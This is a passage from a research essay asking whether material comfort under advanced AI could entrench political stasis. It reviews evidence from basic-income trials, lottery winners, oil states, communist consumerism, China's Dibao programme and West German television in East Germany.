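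### Rivals, and whether anyone would do it

Other countries make permanence less likely. A comfortable population might tolerate a great deal until it saw a neighbour with the same comforts and a working parliament. But rivalry between countries also pushes them to automate, and that rivalry could end. One country might come to dominate the rest, which MacAskill thinks is fairly likely if AI progress becomes explosive. Or two rivals might sign a treaty and build AI systems to enforce it in both countries, although each would need a way to check what the other's systems were really aligned to.

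Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman stress that their claims are mostly about what is feasible rather than what is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution they could never change. But they give some reasons to expect attempts, including that past rulers have often wanted lasting influence and that a very rich society could maintain stability without giving up anything else. They also point out that if there is some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, a society will almost certainly enter one in the end. At one in a thousand a year, the chance is 63 per cent over a thousand years. All of this applies to stable societies in general, including brutal ones and liberal democracies, so it gives little idea of how likely soft lock-in is.

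### How long comfort has to last

Of these mechanisms, only dependence clearly requires comfort. Citizens lose leverage when machines replace them, whether or not they live well afterwards. Skills can decay even when people are angry, an AGI can enforce a constitution that makes people miserable as faithfully as one that makes them comfortable, and in Kunievsky's model a ruling group can stay in control even if nobody is content.

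Comfort could still matter a great deal at the beginning. Reversal would be easiest in the first few decades, while people still had working elections and most of their leverage and skills. Comfort could keep them from trying until the other mechanisms were in place and could maintain the stasis without it.

Keeping people comfortable might also be cheap. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* considers what would happen if American billionaires gave 1 per cent of their wealth to people abroad. Their wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow roughly 70,000-fold, before that 1 per cent could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That wouldn't take long if the economy doubled every few months.

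Davidson's most hopeful argument is that gradual disempowerment, unlike a coup, leaves people time to notice what is going wrong and use powerful AI to fix it. He expects people to try very hard if they are about to lose everything. But in his best case for the opposite view, elites don't coordinate, partly because they aren't going to die and so have only weak selfish reasons to act. A comfortable public would also have only weak selfish reasons to act. On this reasoning, people who lose their jobs and get angry early may be safer from permanent lock-in than people who stay comfortable through the transition.

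## Do welfare payments make people less politically active?

Advanced AI does not yet keep any population in comfort, but researchers can study people who receive money without working for it. One prediction is that such payments make people less politically active, because someone with a secure income may have less to gain from reform and more to lose from disruption.

Payments might instead make people more politically active by giving them the means and confidence to take part. Voting takes time, money and mental effort, and people struggling to pay the rent have little to spare. Political scientists call this explanation the resource model. People whom the state treats decently may also conclude that it listens to them, which makes taking part seem worthwhile.

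Richer people vote more in most Western democracies, which seems to support the resource model. But they also tend to have more education, so surveys can't show that money is the cause. The best evidence comes from cases where chance, or something close to it, decided who got the money. Policy feedback is the effect of a public programme on its recipients' later political behaviour. The political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell (2012) reviewed US and European research on it and concluded that programmes can raise or lower participation, depending on their design.

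### Finland's basic income experiment

In January 2017 the Finnish government began paying 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people a basic income of €560 a month for two years. They kept the money even if they found a job or stopped looking for one. Another 173,222 people stayed on ordinary unemployment benefit, which was worth about the same, but they lost it if they found a job and risked losing it if they stopped looking. The experiment therefore mostly changed the terms of the payment, and the basic income left recipients with more money only if they found work.

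Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024), in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, checked official records to see who voted. Many municipalities had not digitised their electoral rolls, so the study covered only 655 recipients and a comparison group of 53,867. In the municipal elections of April 2017, 36 per cent of the comparison group voted, and turnout among recipients was 2.9 percentage points higher. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time.

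The evidence is stronger for occasional voters. Hirvonen and colleagues used age, education, occupation and similar facts to predict how likely each person was to vote. Among the middle half, whom they treated as occasional voters, basic income raised turnout by 6.5 percentage points, or by 8.4 points with a different prediction method. It had no measurable effect on the least likely quarter or the most likely quarter. In the 2019 parliamentary election, after the payments had ended, turnout among occasional voters was still about 5 points higher. By 2021 the estimate had fallen to 3.3 points and might have been due to chance.

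Turnout rose by 5.4 points among recipients who spent more than nine months of 2017 unemployed, but did not rise among those who spent more than nine months in work. If extra money had caused the overall increase, it should have appeared mainly among recipients who found jobs, so Hirvonen and colleagues suspect that the lack of conditions mattered more than the money. However, the groups were small, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

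A telephone survey near the end of the experiment supports the same conclusion. Recipients trusted parliament and politicians more than the comparison group did, by about a sixth of a standard deviation, and felt more able to influence social issues. However, only 28 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the comparison group responded, and grateful recipients may have been more willing to do so.

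There are other reasons for caution. Recipients received a letter about the programme, while most of the comparison group probably didn't know they were part of an experiment, so some recipients may have voted because they felt the government had noticed them. The first election came only four months after the first payment, too soon to show the effects of years of security. Recipients' dealings with officials also changed less than one might expect. In the first year, 65 per cent still drew up an employment plan with a caseworker, compared with 70 per cent of the comparison group, and many recipients claimed extra benefits that required them to look for work.

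### A thousand dollars a month

An American trial gave people much more money, but it came from non-profit organisations rather than the government. The trial paid 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, the larger payments did not significantly change voting, party loyalty, opinions on policy or trust in institutions. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, the academic paper on the trial, rules out an effect on turnout as large as the usual link between income and voting would predict.

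This result counts against both predictions, since an extra $12,000 a year didn't make people less politically active or more likely to vote. Some recipients did sound like Tocqueville's private citizens. One had stopped following events and decided that "my personal peace is more important". But people in the comparison group gave similar reasons for avoiding politics, and nearly all the recipients said the money had not affected how much they took part.

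The payments did make people like their state's governor slightly more, although the governor had nothing to do with them. OpenResearch suggests that people in a better mood feel warmer towards whoever is in charge. Recipients also rated their own and other racial groups about 2 points higher on a 100-point scale, which fits that explanation. But mood doesn't explain why the effect on governors was larger in Illinois than in Texas. If mood is the reason, rulers could gain some goodwill from comforts that somebody else provides, though in this trial the payments did not increase trust in government.

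### Casino money in North Carolina

Both experiments were temporary, and people might behave differently if they expected the money to last. In the 1990s a casino opened on the reservation of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina, and the tribe began sharing some of the profits among all its adult members. Household incomes rose by about $4,700 a year, or 20 to 25 per cent, and members had good reason to expect the payments to continue indefinitely.

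In *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018) used a study that had followed 1,420 local children and their parents since 1993. They compared how voting changed among tribe members and among neighbours outside the tribe, who did not receive the money. The payments had no detectable effect on parents' voting, and the data make a change of much more than 3 percentage points in either direction unlikely. This was true of both richer and poorer parents.

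None of the children could vote when the payments began. Akee and colleagues compared those who were then 13 or 15 with those who were 17 and had less of their childhood left, and made the same comparison among children outside the tribe. In the poorer half of households, getting the money earlier raised the proportion of elections in which the children later voted by 12 or 13 percentage points. That is a large effect, since children from these households voted in only about 10 per cent of elections on average. The estimate comes from 651 children, only some of them Cherokee, so its exact size is doubtful. The payments may have raised voting partly by helping more of the poorer children finish high school on time. They did not change how often children from the richer half voted.

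These findings suggest that money matters most before political habits form, and then only for people who have little of it. They are less informative about how people behave towards a government that pays them. The tribal government made the payments, but the researchers counted votes in state and federal elections because records of tribal elections were too patchy. The results therefore would not reflect even a large rise or fall in members' activity in tribal politics.

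### Lottery winners still vote

Some lottery winners receive far more than any welfare system pays. *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 400,000 players of four Swedish lotteries, some of whom won $1,400 to $7,000 a month for 10 to 50 years. Large prizes had almost no effect on turnout in national elections, where 91 per cent of the sample voted, or in European ones, where 54 per cent did. Winners were also about as likely as before to run for office, but they became more hostile to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance, presumably because they had more to protect.

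*The Causal Effect of Affluence on Voter Turnout* (Geys and Sørensen, 2025) found that in Norway, winning money in the years just before an election raised turnout by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, a small part of the turnout gap between rich and poor. *Do the rich ditch politics?* (2025), which compares identical twins in Sweden who differ in wealth, comes closest to evidence that wealth makes people less politically active. It found no detectable effect on whether the twins voted, but wealth may have made them less active in other parts of civic life.

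### What claimants learn from the benefits office

Lottery winners' incomes changed far more than those of most Finnish recipients, but their turnout changed less. This may be because claimants learn from how the state treats them. Soss (1999) argued in *Lessons of Welfare* that welfare clients take their experience of one agency as evidence of how government works in general. Clients who find that speaking up at the benefits office has no effect therefore expect the same in politics.

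His example was Aid to Families with Dependent Children, an American programme for poor families that put claimants in a subordinate position. As Hirvonen and colleagues summarise his findings, recipients were confident in their own abilities, and many were proud of having worked out how to get through a difficult system. But they didn't think the system would respond to people like them, so they voted less, acquiescing out of resignation rather than comfort.

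Other scholars have argued the opposite, that supervision, such as requiring poor people to look for work, helps bring them into civic life. Finland's experiment counts against this, because turnout rose when the government relaxed the requirements. But that doesn't mean every condition is harmful. Job training can teach skills that are useful in politics, and having to obtain an identity card may make it easier for people to deal with the state, but having to prove that they have applied for enough jobs does neither.

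Comparing existing programmes can't settle the dispute, because different programmes serve different people. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* notes that universal programmes generally produce engaged voters, while only some means-tested ones do. But it also notes that researchers have struggled to separate the effects of a programme's design from prior differences among its recipients. Finland's experiment is valuable because it assigned the easier terms at random.

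### Pensioners with something to defend

Older Americans are the best-known example of people who became more politically active because they relied on a benefit. Political activity usually rises with income, but Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, found the reverse for activity concerning Social Security, the federal pension programme. Poorer pensioners write more letters about it than richer ones, and are more likely to vote and donate money because of it. She attributes this partly to their greater dependence on the programme. According to a Scholars Strategy Network summary of her research, Social Security makes participation among older people much more equal.

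Social Security gave pensioners income and free time, and made it clear to them how much their welfare depended on government decisions. It also gave very different people a shared identity as recipients, which parties and interest groups could use to organise them. If an AI system replaced the universal pension with a package fitted to each individual, recipients might depend on it just as much without having a common benefit to defend.

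Dependence didn't make pensioners docile. Like Romans on the grain list, they defended something they regarded as theirs by right. But they were defending an existing programme, and citizens who vote in large numbers and write angry letters to politicians could still block every reform. Campbell's findings are therefore stronger evidence against passivity than against political stasis. They do suggest that people who depend on state payments can remain able to bring about change, since the skills they use to defend a pension also help them campaign for something new.

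People may react more strongly to losing a benefit than to gaining one. Baumgartner's *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* reports that expanding benefits in Brazil raised turnout but brought governments little lasting support, while voters appear to have punished governments for lost benefits. If so, a government that hoped to keep people quiet with benefits would find it hard to withdraw them.

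### Who gets the credit?

In *The unintended consequences of social transfer programs* (2025), Katrina Kosec and Cecilia Hyunjung Mo reviewed nearly 90 studies of cash transfers, food aid and similar programmes on six continents. In some studies the programmes increased political engagement, trust in institutions and social cohesion, but in others they may have undermined these. For instance, programmes could cause resentment when they excluded people who felt as needy as the recipients.

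The most consistent finding in Kosec and Mo's *Anti-poverty programs can change how people see the state and each other* was that benefits increased support for the politicians in power, especially when recipients thought a programme was credible and well run. If recipients credited a charity or a foreign donor, the government didn't necessarily gain support. Late payments and unclear eligibility rules could damage trust, while ways to complain and get mistakes corrected strengthened the good effects.

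Soft lock-in depends more on support for incumbents than on low turnout, since grateful voters may turn out in large numbers and keep the same people in office. But elections are supposed to reward governments for good service, and this is only dangerous if voters can't withdraw their support when the service gets worse.

Whom people credit for the money may also explain why the American trial had so little effect. OpenResearch suggests that government payments change political behaviour because people connect them with the government, which they don't do with money from a non-profit. Evidence from Alaska fits this explanation. The state pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, usually between $300 and $2,000, and Hirvonen and colleagues cite research in which these payments raised turnout. The dividends are much smaller than the $12,000 a year that made no difference in the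 trial.

The studies suggest that the way people receive benefits affects their politics more than the amount does. However, this inference compares different countries and kinds of recipient. Finland registers voters automatically and welfare carries little stigma there, which could have made it easier for basic income to raise turnout. A cleaner test would vary the amount and the conditions separately within one country.

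If the inference is right, AI provision could make people more or less politically active. A public system that paid everyone on time, without treating them as suspects, might make them somewhat more active. One that rejected appeals without giving reasons could teach them the same lesson as Soss's welfare agency, even if its payments were generous. If a private company supplied most of what people needed, they might not connect their comfort with politics.

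### How far these studies are from an AI-governed society

None of the welfare programmes made its recipients rich. Finland's €560 a month was about 30 per cent of the national median income, and most recipients needed housing benefit or similar support too. The $1,000 a month in the American trial was too little to retire on. People in both experiments still had to think about work, rent and the end of the payments, so they kept many of the grievances that complete provision might remove.

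Lottery winners come closer to complete provision, but they live among people who haven't won. Their neighbours still complain, and parties still canvass them. Finland's basic income reached about one in a hundred eligible people, too few to change how a union or party operated. Experiments on scattered individuals can't detect how these organisations would change if everyone were comfortable. They might shrink for lack of members, leaving fewer ways to take part even for people who still wanted to.

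Being provided for in childhood may also matter more than being provided for as an adult. The Cherokee study is the most encouraging evidence on this, but its effect appeared only among children from poorer homes, and an AI-governed society that supplied everyone well would have few such children. The study gives no reason to expect that extra money would make children who already had enough more or less politically active as adults.

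Turnout is also a poor measure of demand for change. Voting takes little time and becomes a habit, whereas strikers can lose their jobs. People could vote in every election for fifty years without wanting to change how their country is governed. The American trial also measured opinions on policy and support for democracy, and found no overall change in either. But none of these experiments measured whether recipients became less willing to strike, march or demand new institutions.

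The main experiments also took place in democracies, where dissatisfied voters can safely and legally oppose the government. The results therefore can't show how benefits affect political activity where citizens can't do this, as in China, whose Dibao programme guarantees poor households a minimum income.

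## Have authoritarian governments bought acquiescence with goods and welfare?

Many dictatorships have spent heavily on their citizens, many of whom have stayed quiet. But these governments also jail their critics, so it is hard to tell whether people are quiet because they are content or afraid. The best-known attempts to buy acquiescence are those of the Persian Gulf oil monarchies, communist Eastern Europe and China.

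### Oil instead of taxes

A rentier state is funded by income such as oil revenue, so it depends little on taxing its citizens. The argument that this weakens the demand for representation starts from early modern England and France, where kings who wanted more tax had to bargain with the people who paid it. A ruler with oil revenue can avoid this bargaining, leave incomes untaxed, hand out jobs and subsidies, and use state money to crowd out the independent businesses and associations that might have made demands.

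Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the argument on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. After allowing for income, religion and each country's earlier system of government, he estimated that relying on oil exports as heavily as Kuwait did lowered a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its revenue goes mostly to private owners.

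Ross then tested possible reasons for oil's effect. Countries that relied more on taxing people and companies were more democratic, and allowing for this shrank the estimated effect by 17 per cent. Allowing for government consumption shrank it by 7 per cent, and for military spending by 6 per cent. The tests are crude, but they leave most of the effect unexplained, so they give only modest support to the idea that low taxes and generous spending keep people from demanding democracy.

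Ross reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect when he compared each country only with itself at other times. This is a more serious problem, because it means Saudi Arabia might be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pressed this objection in 2011 with data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for oil and minerals to hold back democracy, and judged that 45 of 53 resource-reliant states had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

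Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries are irrelevant. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments seized control of the industry in the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. This later effect remains when each country is compared with itself over time. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo said, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy.

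If Andersen and Ross are right, oil helps dictators only when the state gets the money. But Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021) argues that any harm oil does to democracy is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers became democratic, and Mexico and Indonesia did so after long dictatorships. Oil money arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, also finds no robust long-run effect of oil on democracy.

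Guyana offers a more recent test. ExxonMobil found vast oil deposits off its coast in 2015, and in 2020 the ruling party refused for five months to accept that it had lost an election. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) blame this on winner-take-all politics and ethnic divisions that are much older than the oil. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, they find no consensus that a political curse exists, but substantial evidence for the narrower claim that oil stabilises existing dictatorships. Ross (2015) reached a similar conclusion in a review of the research.

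Even the narrower claim is about how long regimes last, and a regime can last because it pays its soldiers well. Oil money also didn't prevent a mass revolution from overthrowing the Shah of Iran in 1979. The sociologist Theda Skocpol thought he was vulnerable because he had not ruled in alliance with any independent social class.

### The Gulf's $150 billion

In early 2011 protesters brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, and the Gulf monarchies responded with social spending. Knowledge at Wharton's *To Stave Off Arab Spring Revolts, Saudi Arabia and Fellow Gulf Countries* cites an estimate of $150 billion across the region that year. Saudi Arabia accounted for most of it. HSBC put the Saudi measures at $130 billion, about 30 per cent of the country's GDP, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia leads the way once again*.

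Saudi Arabia stayed mostly calm, with no major protests even after activists called for a "day of rage" in March. The New York Times' *No Tipping Point Yet* (2011) describes the government's approach as a combination of welfare, religious persuasion and "not-so-subtle threats of coercion", and MEED's *Saudi Arabia steps up spending* (2011) mentions strong warnings that the authorities would not tolerate protest. Because the government used both money and warnings, nobody can say how much each did to keep Saudis from protesting.

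The money also caused some discontent. Government employees got a 15 per cent pay rise and a bonus of two months' salary, which led to a wave of complaints from Saudis at private companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), one billionaire prince matched the bonus for his own staff and urged other employers to do the same. *What Money Can't Buy*, a study of rentier societies, notes that earlier fieldwork in the region had also found that unequal distribution caused discontent.

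Kuwait was just as generous but tolerated more opposition. Every citizen received 1,000 dinars (about $3,600), plus free basic foods for more than a year, but the opposition still held a series of large protests. The New Republic's *Silent Arab Springs* reports an estimate of 100,000 people at the largest, in late 2012, which would be about one in fourteen Kuwaiti citizens. In Bahrain, the king promised every family 1,000 dinars just before the uprising of February 2011, but it went ahead anyway, and he ended it by force with help from Saudi troops. The three countries differ in many other ways, but their experience suggests that gifts prevent much less protest when people are less afraid or have deeper grievances.

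### Loyal citizens who follow politics

Hertog (2020), in *The rentier mentality, 30 years on*, found in surveys that individual Gulf citizens are unusually interested in politics, as well as loyal to their governments and confident in them. Their interest suggests they are less passive than rentier theory predicts, and it distinguishes them from Tocqueville's private citizens, who stopped paying attention. But people may hide their opinions from an interviewer where criticism is dangerous, so the loyalty is harder to interpret than the interest.

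Rulers can also win support through fear of disorder, which costs them less than welfare. In *The Political Economy of Sectarianism in the Gulf*, Gengler (2016) analysed surveys from Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar and found that citizens who prioritised security would accept worse economic performance in return for stability. Gengler argues that this gives rulers a reason to exaggerate foreign threats and set religious groups against one another, although they can't always control the resulting hostility.

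Saudi Arabia particularly needed cheap support at the time because oil prices had fallen and the government expected a 2016 deficit equal to 60 per cent of its revenue. It raised fuel prices by 40 per cent and cut other subsidies. A week later it executed a dissident Shia cleric, which many observers saw as an attempt to distract the public. If they were right, the government was using fear in place of subsidies as its money ran short.

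### Consumer goods after the tanks

Communist governments in Eastern Europe had little oil to sell, but several offered a similar exchange. People who stayed out of politics could expect a secure job, a cheap flat and perhaps a car. Each government made this offer after it had shown what would happen to people who refused.

Hungary is the most famous example. Soviet troops crushed a revolution there in November 1956, killing about 2,500 Hungarians, and around 200,000 people fled. The new leader, János Kádár, had hundreds executed, including the former prime minister Imre Nagy. He eased the repression only afterwards, from the early 1960s, when he released most political prisoners, declared that whoever was not against the regime was with it, and gradually allowed small private businesses, better-stocked shops and some travel to the West. Westerners called this system "goulash communism".

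Many Hungarians probably did prefer this to another uprising, and some still remember the Kádár years fondly. But the government paid for much of the comfort with foreign loans. By the late 1980s Hungary had the highest debt per person in the Soviet bloc, and living standards were slipping. Nor had relative comfort made people forget how the bargain began. In June 1989 a huge crowd attended Nagy's reburial in Budapest, 31 years after his execution.

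Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 to end a programme of liberal reforms. Nearly half a million people then left the Communist Party or lost their membership, and many professionals ended up stoking boilers or washing windows. Everyone else had access to consumer goods and weekend cottages. In his 1978 essay *The Power of the Powerless*, the playwright Václav Havel described the system as a meeting of dictatorship and consumer society. His example is a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his shop window, though he doesn't care about it and wants only to be left alone. Havel thought an honest sign would say that the greengrocer was afraid and therefore obedient.

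Czechoslovakia is also the best evidence that such a bargain can collapse while the shops are still stocked. Its economy was stagnant by 1989, but it had little foreign debt and no severe shortages. After police beat student demonstrators that November, hundreds of thousands of people filled the streets of Prague, and the party gave up its monopoly on power within two weeks. Goods had kept people quiet only while protest looked hopeless. By then it no longer did, because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made it clear that he wouldn't send tanks, and the Polish and East German regimes were already giving way.

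East Germany's rulers used Soviet tanks to put down a workers' uprising in 1953 and built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop people leaving. Erich Honecker, who took over in 1971, promised new housing and kept rents and food prices very low. He also relied on the Stasi, a secret police force that had about 91,000 full-time employees by 1989, roughly one for every 180 people. East Germans could see on West German television how much better their neighbours lived, so even real improvements disappointed them. In October 1989 the chief planner told the leadership that just to stop the country's foreign debt growing, they would have to cut living standards by 25 to 30 per cent.

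Hungary had opened its border with Austria by then, and tens of thousands of East Germans were leaving that way. Hirschman's original theory suggested that this should have weakened protest at home by removing the most dissatisfied people. But in a 1993 article he concluded that exit had strengthened voice, because seeing so many people leave persuaded others to march. People who had seemed resigned for years turned out to want major change.

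### Paying likely protesters in China

China's government has used welfare payments more selectively. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, state-owned companies laid off nearly 30 million workers, many of whom had expected a job for life, and protests spread. The government introduced the Dibao minimum income in response to those workers, according to Ho, Béland and colleagues (2022) in *Social policies in democratic and authoritarian regimes*. India also introduced a large programme for the poor after popular pressure, but activists there got it into a party's election platform.

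The political scientist Jennifer Pan argues in *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020) that Dibao later became a tool of control. After demonstrations by the spiritual movement Falun Gong alarmed the Communist Party in 1999, local officials began enrolling people whom the state regarded as potential troublemakers. The benefit made these people depend on the state and gave officials a reason to keep in regular contact with them. Pan calls this "repressive assistance".

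Vortherms (2022), reviewing Pan's *Welfare for Autocrats*, praises the range of its evidence, which includes more than 100 interviews, a field experiment with local governments and a survey of 100 neighbourhoods in four cities. Pan found that people on the watch list were more likely to receive Dibao than others who were just as poor. This damaged people's view of the government's competence and legitimacy. Those who miss out may also protest, and Pan thinks the programme could create more discontent among them than it prevents among the people it targets.

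Dibao is therefore poor evidence that comfort pacifies a population, because it pays too little to make anyone comfortable and combines payment with surveillance. But it shows how an authoritarian government might use an AI system that distributes benefits. The system could predict who was likely to protest and offer them a better flat. If others worked out the rule, they would have a reason to seem likely to protest too.

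### When prosperity raises demands

Some research predicts that material security makes people less acquiescent. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argued in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005) that people who no longer worry about survival care more about choosing how to live, and so demand more freedom. Using surveys from about 80 societies, they found that countries where more people held these "self-expression values" tended to have stronger democracies. Sirianne Dahlum and Carl Henrik Knutsen re-examined the claim in 2017 and found no robust evidence that such values lead to democracy. Living in a democracy may instead encourage people to hold them.

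Prosperity can also raise expectations that a government then fails to meet. In 1962 the sociologist James Davies proposed that revolutions are most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a sharp reversal. Suppose living standards start at 100 and grow by 5 per cent a year for ten years, reaching 163. People expect 171 the next year. If a slump instead cuts living standards by 10 per cent, to 147, people are still much richer than at the start but 14 per cent worse off than they expected.

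Communist Poland fits Davies's theory well. After soldiers killed dozens of people during protests over food prices in 1970, a new leader borrowed heavily from the West and real wages rose quickly. When the government tried to raise food prices in 1976 and again in 1980, workers went on strike, and the 1980 strikes produced Solidarity, an independent union with nearly ten million members. But the theory is easier to fit to past revolutions than to use for prediction, because many slumps don't lead to revolution. It also gives little reason to expect a revolution against a government that could keep improving living standards forever.

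### Does it matter how people get rich?

One way to reconcile all this is that wealth makes people demanding only if they earn it through work that also gives them education, independence and bargaining power. Ross quotes Inglehart's remark that if wealth alone produced democracy, "Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies". On this view, South Korea and Taiwan became democratic from the late 1980s partly because decades of industrial growth had created large numbers of educated workers, whereas oil can make a country rich without creating such a workforce.

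Bargaining power may explain more than values do. Polish shipyard workers could halt production by striking. Foreigners do much of the work in the Gulf's private sector, and a government can deport them if they strike. Citizens with comfortable government jobs have less power to disrupt the economy, whatever they think of their rulers.

The explanation doesn't fit China or Singapore. China grew rich through factories and universities, and Singapore has one of the world's best-educated workforces, but neither has had a change of ruling party since its economic rise began. Both governments also restrict opposition, so their citizens may want more freedom than they can safely demand. People in an AI-governed society would probably be well educated at first, like South Koreans, but might come to live on income they didn't earn, like the citizens of an oil monarchy, a transition no country has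 yet gone through.

### The intelligence curse

The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, predicts that AI will put every government and large company in the position of an oil state. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine think that those in power look after people largely because they need them. They expect governments and companies to stop paying for schools, wages and welfare once AI replaces human labour and supplies the revenue, because that spending will no longer bring a return.

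Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. If taxes on AI companies approached that share, a government would depend much less on its citizens' work. The analogy with oil is sound here, and AI would reduce this dependence further than oil does because it could also replace officials and soldiers.

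The comparison with oil is weaker on who gets the money. Oil seems to have strengthened dictators only after they took the profits from foreign companies, and most countries will probably buy their AI from abroad. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares today's AI suppliers with the American and European companies that produced oil in the Middle East in the twentieth century. The government of a country that imports its AI might lose income tax revenue without gaining a windfall. Even a country with its own AI companies would have to tax them, and they could demand influence in return, as merchants once did when they bargained with kings, which would give representation to a few companies but not to the public.

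Oil also runs out, and its price can collapse. That gives oil states a reason to educate their people and develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove this incentive because, unlike oil, AI won't run out. If so, an AI-funded bargain might avoid the kind of revenue shortfall that forced Saudi Arabia to cut subsidies. But competition between AI suppliers could still reduce the profits available to tax.

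The analogy may also exaggerate the danger to rich democracies. Ross estimated that starting to export $10 billion of oil a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points within five years if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. Similarly, in a model from Princeton University, regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to avoid a resource curse, although an outside shock can still push a diversified economy into one.

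Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per person. It also kept funding its government through heavy taxes on its citizens. Drago and Laine accept that few countries could copy this. One commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that its comparison of Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo can't prove that institutions made the difference, because the two countries differ in too many other ways.

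### Why would rulers stay generous?

Drago and Laine expect most people to end up poor, which is nearly the opposite of soft lock-in. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, makes a similar argument and claims that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This claim is wrong about both countries. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person and also kept one ruler for decades, but most of its people stayed very poor.

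The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine discuss, explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Rulers would rather keep the money, but they build hospitals and schools if they fear an uprising, as Oman's sultan did when he faced a rebellion in the early 1970s. Their generosity therefore depends on citizens being able to threaten them, and Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and autonomous drones could remove that threat.

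If Eibl and Hertog are right, a dictatorship whose AI systems could prevent any uprising would have little reason to keep its people comfortable. It might still do so, because AI could make comfort very cheap to provide and some rulers like to be popular, but its citizens couldn't force it to. A democracy could give people a legal right to a share of AI income while their votes still mattered, but the resulting comfort would last only as long as those in power had to obey the law.

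## Does entertainment draw people away from politics?

Entertainment is probably the cheapest comfort a government could offer, and AI could make as much of it as anyone wants to watch. The worry is that people who spend their evenings on films and games may learn less about politics, take less part in it, or become more satisfied with life and with whoever is in charge. Any of these effects can occur without the others. People who can't name a candidate may still vote, and even satisfied viewers may protest if the government takes their programmes away. Satisfaction would make people want change less, while losing political knowledge or the habit of taking part would make them less able to bring it about.

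As with welfare payments, the best evidence on television comes from cases where chance, such as an accident of geography or timing, determined who received it.

### Watching the West from East Germany

*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) found that West German television helped stabilise communism in East Germany overall. Many scholars instead credit the broadcasts with undermining it, since they showed viewers a richer and freer country every night. Most East Germans could receive them, but the district of Dresden, in the south-east, was largely out of range. In a survey from the winter of 1988–89, about two-thirds of respondents there never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent in other districts.

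The survey covered 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, who put unmarked questionnaires in a sealed urn. Viewers supported the regime about as much as non-viewers did. But people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch, which would hide any calming effect, so Kern and Hainmueller compared places with and without the signal. Suppose average support is 0.13 points higher where the signal reaches, and watching is 65 percentage points more common there. If reception affects support only through watching, the effect on people who watch only because the signal reaches them is 0.13 divided by 0.65, or 0.2 points. The real estimates were about that size on a four-point scale, or an 11 to 15 per cent increase in support.

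Entertainment is the most likely explanation. Watching raised people's satisfaction with their leisure options by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The evidence is weaker that news about crime and unemployment also put viewers off the West. Their attachment to West Germany fell by less than half as much as their leisure satisfaction rose, and that fall could be due to chance.

Applications to emigrate show a similar pattern, although applicants risked losing their jobs. Between 1985 and 1988, counties in the Dresden district without reception averaged 6.0 applications a year per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception. The comparison covers only 16 counties. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had put up an illegal satellite dish, local officials reported that people were "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The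 officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate. In August 1988 the party leadership allowed almost all private dishes.

Fifteen months later the Berlin Wall fell. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) summarises a second study, in which Kern matched counties that could receive West German television with similar ones that couldn't. Protest spread at about the same speed in both. Seeing marches on the news therefore doesn't seem to have brought many more people onto the streets, and the extra satisfaction that television gave them didn't noticeably keep them at home. That satisfaction, like the consumer goods in Czechoslovakia, may have had little effect once protest looked likely to succeed.

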